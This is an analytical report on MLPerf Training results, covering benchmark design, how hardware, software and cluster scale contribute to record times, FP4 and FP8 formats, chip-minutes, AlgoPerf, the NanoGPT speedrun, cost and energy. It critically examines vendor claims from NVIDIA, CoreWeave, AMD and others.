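The clock stops when the model's cross-entropy loss (also called log perplexity) on held-out text falls to 3.6. Each update must use at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. MLCommons set that minimum because DeepSeek trained with batches of up to 15,360 sequences, and because it wanted to prevent record attempts with tiny batches that nobody would use in production.

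MLCommons calls the benchmark "a small slice" of full training, and NVIDIA's speed figures allow a rough estimate of its size. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 system with its June 2026 software processes 6,338 tokens per second per GPU on this model. At that rate, CoreWeave's 8,192 GPUs would process about 6.3 billion tokens in 2.02 minutes, enough for 100 updates at the minimum batch size. The true token count is probably lower, since large clusters lose time to communication. DeepSeek trained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the benchmark covers about 0.04% of that, or less. Even at the full rate, the 8,192 GPUs would need more than three days to process all 14.8 trillion.

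The two minutes also exclude setup and compilation. NVIDIA's claim that customers can "compress standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours" therefore goes well beyond the results, which are only times for completing the benchmark.

The other language-model benchmarks cover different parts of training. The Llama 3.1 405B benchmark also started from a finished model with a replaced tokenizer. The two smaller pretraining benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B, start from random parameters and stop early. MLCommons describes the gpt-oss 20B benchmark as a "representative sliver" of training, though it can only represent the beginning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on government reports is probably the closest to a complete job, because companies often adapt a finished model with a short run on a small data set. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters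 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Breaks in the series

No benchmark has lasted from 2018 to 2026. The two translation benchmarks last appeared in v0.7, the Go benchmark in v2.1, and ResNet-50 and GPT-3 in v4.1. Llama 3.1 405B ran for three rounds, v5.0 to v6.0, and is not on NVIDIA's list of the seven v6.1 benchmarks. A new recommendation model, DLRMv4, replaced DLRM-DCNv2 in v6.1. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark dates only from June 2026, so the longest current record for a very large model spans two rounds.

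MLCommons makes these changes so that the suite resembles what companies train. It replaced GPT-3 because newer models had adopted several techniques that GPT-3 lacked, including a different way of encoding each token's position. The replacement also processes passages of 8,192 tokens, four times as long as GPT-3's. For v6.0, Shriya Rishab, a co-chair of the working group, said that all the major new generative models of the previous two years used sparse computation, in which only part of the model works on each token. The working group chose gpt-oss 20B for organizations with less money because it runs on a single server with eight GPUs and needs no large download to start.

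These are good reasons if the purpose is to help someone buy a system this year, but a time from one benchmark can't be compared with a time from its successor. The GPT-3 benchmark took 3.4 minutes in 2024 and the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark took 10 minutes in 2025. The second model is more than twice as large and its benchmark starts and stops at different points, so the longer time does not mean that training became slower.

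A change of target can make times from different rounds hard to compare even when the model stays the same. Between v0.5 and v0.6, MLPerf raised ResNet-50's target by one percentage point and began to allow the LARS optimizer. Stanford DAWN's experiments suggest that no simple adjustment to the older times would account for the higher target. The group found that tuning training to reach 91% or 92% top-5 accuracy sooner could keep the model from ever reaching 93%. An entrant facing a higher target might therefore use a different training schedule from the start.

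### Who enters, and with what

A record also depends on which systems companies decide to enter. The fastest FLUX.1 time rose from 12.5 minutes in November 2025 to 17.1 minutes in June 2026, although NVIDIA's hardware and software had not become slower. The earlier result used 1,152 GPUs, and nobody ran FLUX.1 on a system that large in June. CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 record had little competition at its scale. The company says no other submitter in v6.0 ran that benchmark on more than 2,048 GB300 GPUs.

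NVIDIA says that 80% of closed-division entries in v6.1 ran on its platforms, with entries from 20 partner organizations. That share is evidence of how widely companies sell and rent its systems, but the entries are not independent tests of its chips. For example, Krai, a British benchmarking company, based its v6.0 fine-tuning entries on code that NVIDIA had written for an earlier round, which the rules allow. A missing entry also doesn't show that a chip is slow. A company may stay out because its result would be poor or because preparing an entry takes engineers away from customers, and readers can't tell which from the results.

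Even within the closed division, a time partly reflects the prescribed settings. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of 72 GB300 GPUs, starting at 475 minutes. In the open division, it cut the warm-up to 150 updates and finished in 158 minutes. When it also used a smaller batch, it finished in 50. HPE rightly credits careful tuning, but the gain also shows how badly settings meant for thousands of GPUs can suit a single rack. The record for the largest cluster and the time for a small one come from the same settings, which favor the large cluster.

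Small differences between entries mean little, because MLCommons estimates the remaining uncertainty at very roughly ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for the others. CoreWeave says it was 9.7% faster than the next submitter with the same setup at training Llama 3.1 8B, a gap barely large enough to take seriously.

There is some evidence that others can repeat the results. AMD's partners came within 6% of its own times on the two smaller Llama benchmarks, and AMD publishes instructions for rerunning its entries. The submitters' descriptions are less reliable than the times, because MLCommons prints them without endorsing them. For example, ASUSTeK reports 84.85 for DeepSeek 671B on an eight-GPU server. That can't be right if the unit is minutes, because the same benchmark took 1,024 GB300 GPUs about eight minutes. The figure probably belongs to gpt-oss 20B, which took the cloud company Lambda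 96.46 minutes on eight GPUs.

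## Separating hardware, software and scale in the results

In June 2026, the fastest system with NVIDIA chips finished the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark in 4.46 minutes using 1,024 GPUs, and the nearest rival, built on AMD chips, took 58.63 minutes using 16. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) reported this as a 13.1-fold gap. The same article lists times for eight GPUs of each kind: 86.8 minutes for AMD's MI355X, 82.2 for NVIDIA's GB200 and 63.5 for the newer GB300. With equal numbers of chips, the MI355X took about 6% longer than the GB200 and 37% longer than the GB300.

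A record time depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the software, and all three usually change from one record to the next. The effect of one can be isolated by comparing two entries that match on the other two. Few pairs of MLPerf entries match exactly, but several come close.

### Software on unchanged hardware

The first two MLPerf rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, were six months apart, and the hardware did not change between them. Mattson and colleagues found that the best 16-chip entries in v0.6 were on average 1.3 times as fast as those in v0.5. This probably understates the improvement, since three of the five benchmarks compared had higher targets in the second round. But part of the gain came from rule changes, such as allowing the LARS optimizer for large ResNet-50 batches. That change probably helped 16-chip systems less than large ones.

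Over the same six months, the number of chips behind the fastest entries rose by an average factor of 5.5, though the chart's caption gives 5.5 as the maximum. The chips themselves had not changed, so they do not explain the falling record times. Better software helped submitters use larger clusters, so the effects of software and scale are not fully separate. Mattson and colleagues believe that much of the improvement went into software that ordinary users also run, but they did not measure this.

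The sources of the speedup are easier to separate for the Llama 3.1 405B record of November 2025. NVIDIA (2025) reported that its 10-minute run on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs was 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell entry of the previous round, which used 2,496 GPUs. NVIDIA also entered a system with 2,560 GPUs, which took 18.79 minutes and which it describes as 45% faster than the earlier entry. Since those two systems had nearly the same number of GPUs, software and a new number format contributed a factor of about 1.45. Doubling the number of GPUs contributed another factor of 1.88.

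Companies don't always separate the effects of hardware, software and scale. In June 2026, CoreWeave completed the same benchmark in 9.77 minutes, 2.8 times as fast as its v5.0 entry. It says the gain came from software, not more GPUs. But the new entry used 4,096 GPUs, and the largest Blackwell entry in v5.0 used 2,496. If CoreWeave's earlier entry was no larger than that, the extra GPUs could account for a factor of at least 1.6. The remaining factor of 1.7 also includes a change of chip, since Blackwell Ultra GPUs first appeared in MLPerf Training in v5.1.

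Software gains also depend on how slow the software was at the start. NVIDIA says that its changes to JAX, a programming framework, made training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300 GPUs nearly ten times as fast in six months, reaching 1,025 trillion operations per second per GPU. On the same model and type of GPU, NVIDIA's NeMo software had gained only 1.3-fold in three months, but it reached 1,648 trillion. Most of the JAX gain therefore came from catching up with faster software. These figures measure throughput, not time-to-train.

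### One generation of chips against the next

On DeepSeek-V3 in v6.1, Vera Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300 with 1,024 GPUs each (4.14 minutes against 8.03). "Up to 2x" describes only this result, the largest gain of the round. NVIDIA's figures for the other six benchmarks at matched sizes range from 1.4 to 1.6, so the typical gain across the suite is about 1.5.

Even at matched sizes, this is a comparison of whole systems. Vera Rubin has faster links between GPUs and newer network adapters as well as a new chip. Engineers have also had a year longer to tune software for the GB300, so the gap may widen as Vera Rubin's software improves. NVIDIA says it has already cut Vera Rubin's times on three benchmarks with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified those runs.

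The June round has a longer series of matched pairs. Wccftech's list gives DeepSeek-V3 times for the GB200 and GB300 at five sizes, from which the last two columns follow:

| GPUs | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 speedup | GB300 chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.44 min | 33.43 min | 1.48× | 8,560 |
| 512 | 27.61 min | 17.52 min | 1.58× | 8,970 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 min | 5.54 min | 1.42× | 11,340 |
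| 4,096 | 4.38 min | 3.09 min | 1.42× | 12,660 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 min | 2.02 min | 1.65× | 16,560 |

The two largest systems were separate entries from different companies. The statements that MLCommons published with the round show that CoreWeave set the 2.02-minute record on GB300 GPUs, while NVIDIA's own 8,192-GPU entry used GB200s. The 1.65-fold gap therefore also reflects the two companies' networks and tuning. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page lists both the record and NVIDIA's 8,192-GPU run, so the two are easy to confuse. Wccftech's lists also use "GB200" loosely, applying it to at least one system built from B200 servers, which use the same generation of chip.

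NVIDIA attributes the GB300's lead to more memory and a larger power budget. With more memory, each GPU can hold a larger part of the model, so the GPUs exchange less data. The larger power budget lets each GPU draw more electricity, but the customer pays for it.

### Number formats

FP4 is a low-precision format that stores each number in four bits, which allows only 16 different values. The older FP8 format uses eight bits. Blackwell GPUs do FP4 arithmetic twice as fast as FP8, and Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the kind in the GB300, do it three times as fast as FP8.

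NVIDIA submitted the first FP4 results to MLPerf Training in v5.1. FP4 can represent so few values that rounding errors can keep a model from reaching the target, so NVIDIA switched back to FP8 for the last few updates, a step it calls "healing". The gain from FP4 needed both new circuits and a new training method, so it makes little sense to credit either alone.

A rough split is still possible for Llama 3.1 405B. With FP4, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs were three times as fast as the same number of GPUs from the previous generation, Hopper. Performance per Blackwell GPU had risen by 42% since the previous round, when NVIDIA had not yet adopted FP4. If FP4 and other software improvements account for a factor of 1.42, the change of chip accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1. A buyer who can't use FP4, perhaps because it harms a particular model, should expect a speedup closer to 2.1 than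 to 3.

AMD's claims need the same caution, because its 3.5-fold gain from the MI300X to the MI355X also includes a move from an 8-bit to a 4-bit format.

Readers can't tell from the times alone which formats the two v6.1 systems used for DeepSeek-V3. CoreWeave's June entries on that benchmark used MXFP8, an 8-bit format. If the Vera Rubin entry used FP4 and the GB300 entry did not, some of the twofold gain would also be available on the older chip. The quality target guards against a format that harms learning, but only over the short stretch of training the benchmark covers.

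### What extra chips cost in chip-minutes

Multiplying the number of chips by the training time gives chip-minutes, a rough measure of the computing resources a run used. MLPerf does not publish this figure. NVIDIA often quotes performance per GPU, but notes that it is not an official MLPerf metric either.

In v6.1, 1,024 GB300 GPUs took 8.03 minutes, or about 8,200 chip-minutes. In v6.0, CoreWeave's 8,192 GPUs took 2.02 minutes, or about 16,500 chip-minutes. With eight times as many chips, CoreWeave's run was about four times as fast and used about twice as many chip-minutes.

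That example overstates how much scale increases chip-minutes, because the software seems to have improved between June and November. Larger clusters normally use more, yet 1,024 GPUs in November used slightly fewer than 256 GPUs had in June. Going by the June figures in the table, 1,024 GPUs would have used about 10,000 chip-minutes in June. The increase from that to 8,192 GPUs is closer to 65% than 100%.

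CoreWeave's three June entries are a cleaner comparison because they share the same company, round, chip and number format. Going from 2,048 GPUs to 8,192 made training 2.7 times as fast and used 46% more chip-minutes. CoreWeave calls this "near-linear", which seems generous. Going from 4,096 GPUs to 8,192 saved just over a minute. Communication between GPUs and the extra training that large batches require could both reduce efficiency, but the finishing times don't show how much each contributes.

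Companies usually quote scaling efficiency, the speedup divided by the increase in chips, but the figure means little without the range of system sizes it covers. CoreWeave's figures give 68%. Koparkar reports about 97% for Vera Rubin on the same benchmark, but only from 256 GPUs to 1,024, a range over which the GB300 also lost little efficiency. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA reported 85% from 512 GPUs to 5,120. Cisco reported 76–80% for a single doubling of the chip count on smaller language models.

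### AlgoPerf

MLPerf's closed division fixes the model and the training method so that the hardware can vary. In MLCommons' AlgoPerf, every entry runs on the same hardware, and entrants compete only on the training algorithm, which must work across several tasks. As in MLPerf, the score depends on the time needed to reach a target.

The rules also account for tuning effort, which MLPerf times leave out. Under the external tuning rules, entrants must specify in advance a range of settings not specific to any task, and the score uses the best result from a handful of trials. Under the self-tuning rules, the algorithm gets no outside help, and any time it spends finding settings counts as training time. An entrant who needed hundreds of trials to find a fast setting would gain nothing from them on a new task.

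On each task, MLCommons compares every entry's time with the fastest entry's. It then plots the share of tasks that an entry finishes within 1.5 times the fastest time, twice the fastest time and so on. The score is the area under this curve, and an entry that was fastest on every task would score 1. The score favors algorithms that do reasonably well on every task over those that win one and fail on the rest.

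The first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. Distributed Shampoo won under the external tuning rules. It adjusts parameters in groups, accounting for how they interact, whereas Adam scales each one separately. Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of Adam that needs no preset learning-rate schedule, won under the self-tuning rules with a score of 0.854, against 0.819 for the organizers' baseline. The scoring curve ends at four times the fastest time, so if a failure counts as 4, these scores correspond to averages of about 1.44 and 1.54 times the fastest, a difference of only about 7%. The other self-tuning entries scored 0.33 or less, which suggests that training well on unfamiliar tasks without tuning is hard.

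### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest started by the programmer Keller Jordan, also fixes the hardware but has only one task. Entrants train a language model with 124 million active parameters on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. The project's record list, copied on Ecosyste.ms, starts in May 2024 with a plain program that took 45 minutes to train the model. The same run took 90 minutes on eight older A100 GPUs, so changing the chip alone doubled the speed.

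By June 2026 the record was 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a 35-fold improvement in two years on the same type and number of chips. This is probably a poor guide to progress on large models, because the first program was not written to compete on speed and entrants have since tuned everything to one small model and one target. A change that saves two seconds here may not speed up training for a model a thousand times larger.

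*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of how much time each change saved during one stretch of 2025. Ten changes to the model or training method saved about 19 seconds in total, including about 4 from varying how far back in the text the model looks. Six engineering changes saved about 9 seconds, including about 3 from a faster program for the attention calculation. The boundary between the two groups is blurry, since the first includes wider use of a 16-bit number format, which could also count as engineering.

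AI systems now work on the speedrun too. Wang credits the latest improvement, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, to work by the company Recursive on using AI to improve AI. The AI company Prime Intellect let coding agents work on the speedrun by themselves and released logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching through optimizers and settings and at combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped work, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but could spend hours on the same few settings.

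Researchers have also used the contest's history to test AI agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* contains 19 tasks. In each one, an agent starts with the program behind one record and must reproduce the next improvement, with or without hints. The agent's success is easy to measure because the target and hardware are fixed.

### Time-to-train as evidence of progress

People often compare falling MLPerf times with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The ResNet-50 record fell from 6.3 minutes in December 2018 to half a minute in July 2020, about a 13-fold improvement in 19 months. Doubling every two years would give a factor of 1.7. But the number of chips used rose from 640 to 4,096, so chip-minutes (the number of chips multiplied by the training time) fell only by half, from about 4,000 to 2,000. This twofold improvement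 is close to Moore's law, although the comparison is rough because the chips were of different kinds and the accuracy target had risen.

GPT-3 is a clearer case, because the records from June 2023 to June 2024 all used H100 GPUs. The time fell from 10.9 minutes to 3.4, while total GPU time stayed at about 39,000 chip-minutes. Software improvements may have offset the usual losses from scaling up. A forecaster who extrapolated the record times would mostly be predicting how many GPUs companies will use for one benchmark entry.

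Studies of algorithmic progress avoid this problem by counting arithmetic operations instead of minutes. In the best-known early example, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took 44 times less computation by 2019. MLPerf's closed division can't show this kind of progress because its rules fix the model and the training method.

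Counting operations misses some software improvements, such as using a chip more fully or switching to shorter numbers, which save time without reducing the number of operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* looks at how much this matters in the NanoGPT speedrun, using estimates by two AI systems, Claude and Codex, of the operations behind each record. Savings in operations tracked savings in time well, and other improvements contributed fairly little. This roughly fits the 2025 list, in which engineering accounted for about a third of the seconds saved. However, the estimates come from AI systems reading other people's code, and the contest is small. Large training runs spread over thousands of GPUs have more communication to speed up, so engineering could matter more there.

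### Cost and energy

For one type of chip at a fixed hourly price, cost is proportional to chip-hours. CoreWeave's two-minute DeepSeek-V3 run used about 276 GPU-hours, and the 256-GPU run that took 33 minutes used about 143. The faster run would cost nearly twice as much, so the record shows how quickly a customer could train the model but not how to train it most cheaply.

Chip-minutes are a poor guide to cost when the chips differ. Vera Rubin used about half as many chip-minutes as the GB300 on 1,024 GPUs, but it would save money only if renting one cost less than about twice as much as renting a GB300. MLPerf results don't include prices. Mattson and colleagues argued that no single measure of cost or power could cover rented systems, company-owned systems and prototypes. For cloud systems, they derived a measure of scale from the processors, memory and accelerators, and found that it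 closely followed prices at three large providers. They planned to measure power separately for company-owned systems.

Systems can also rank differently on speed and energy use. In a statement published by MLCommons, the benchmarking company Krai compared two NVIDIA systems with equal numbers of GPUs on the Llama 2 70B fine-tuning benchmark. The GH200 took 30–35% longer than the H200 but drew about 510 watts per chip instead of 700. Multiplying time by power shows that the GH200 used 2–5% less energy.

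Hewlett Packard Enterprise claims a tenfold energy saving from retuning its Llama 3.1 405B run, which cut training time from 475 minutes to 50 on the same rack. The claim is plausible because the hardware was the same, but it assumes that the rack drew about the same power in both runs. That assumption is unsafe when comparing different generations of chips. NVIDIA gives a larger power budget as one reason for the GB300's speed, and a chip that trains twice as fast saves energy only if it draws less than twice the power.
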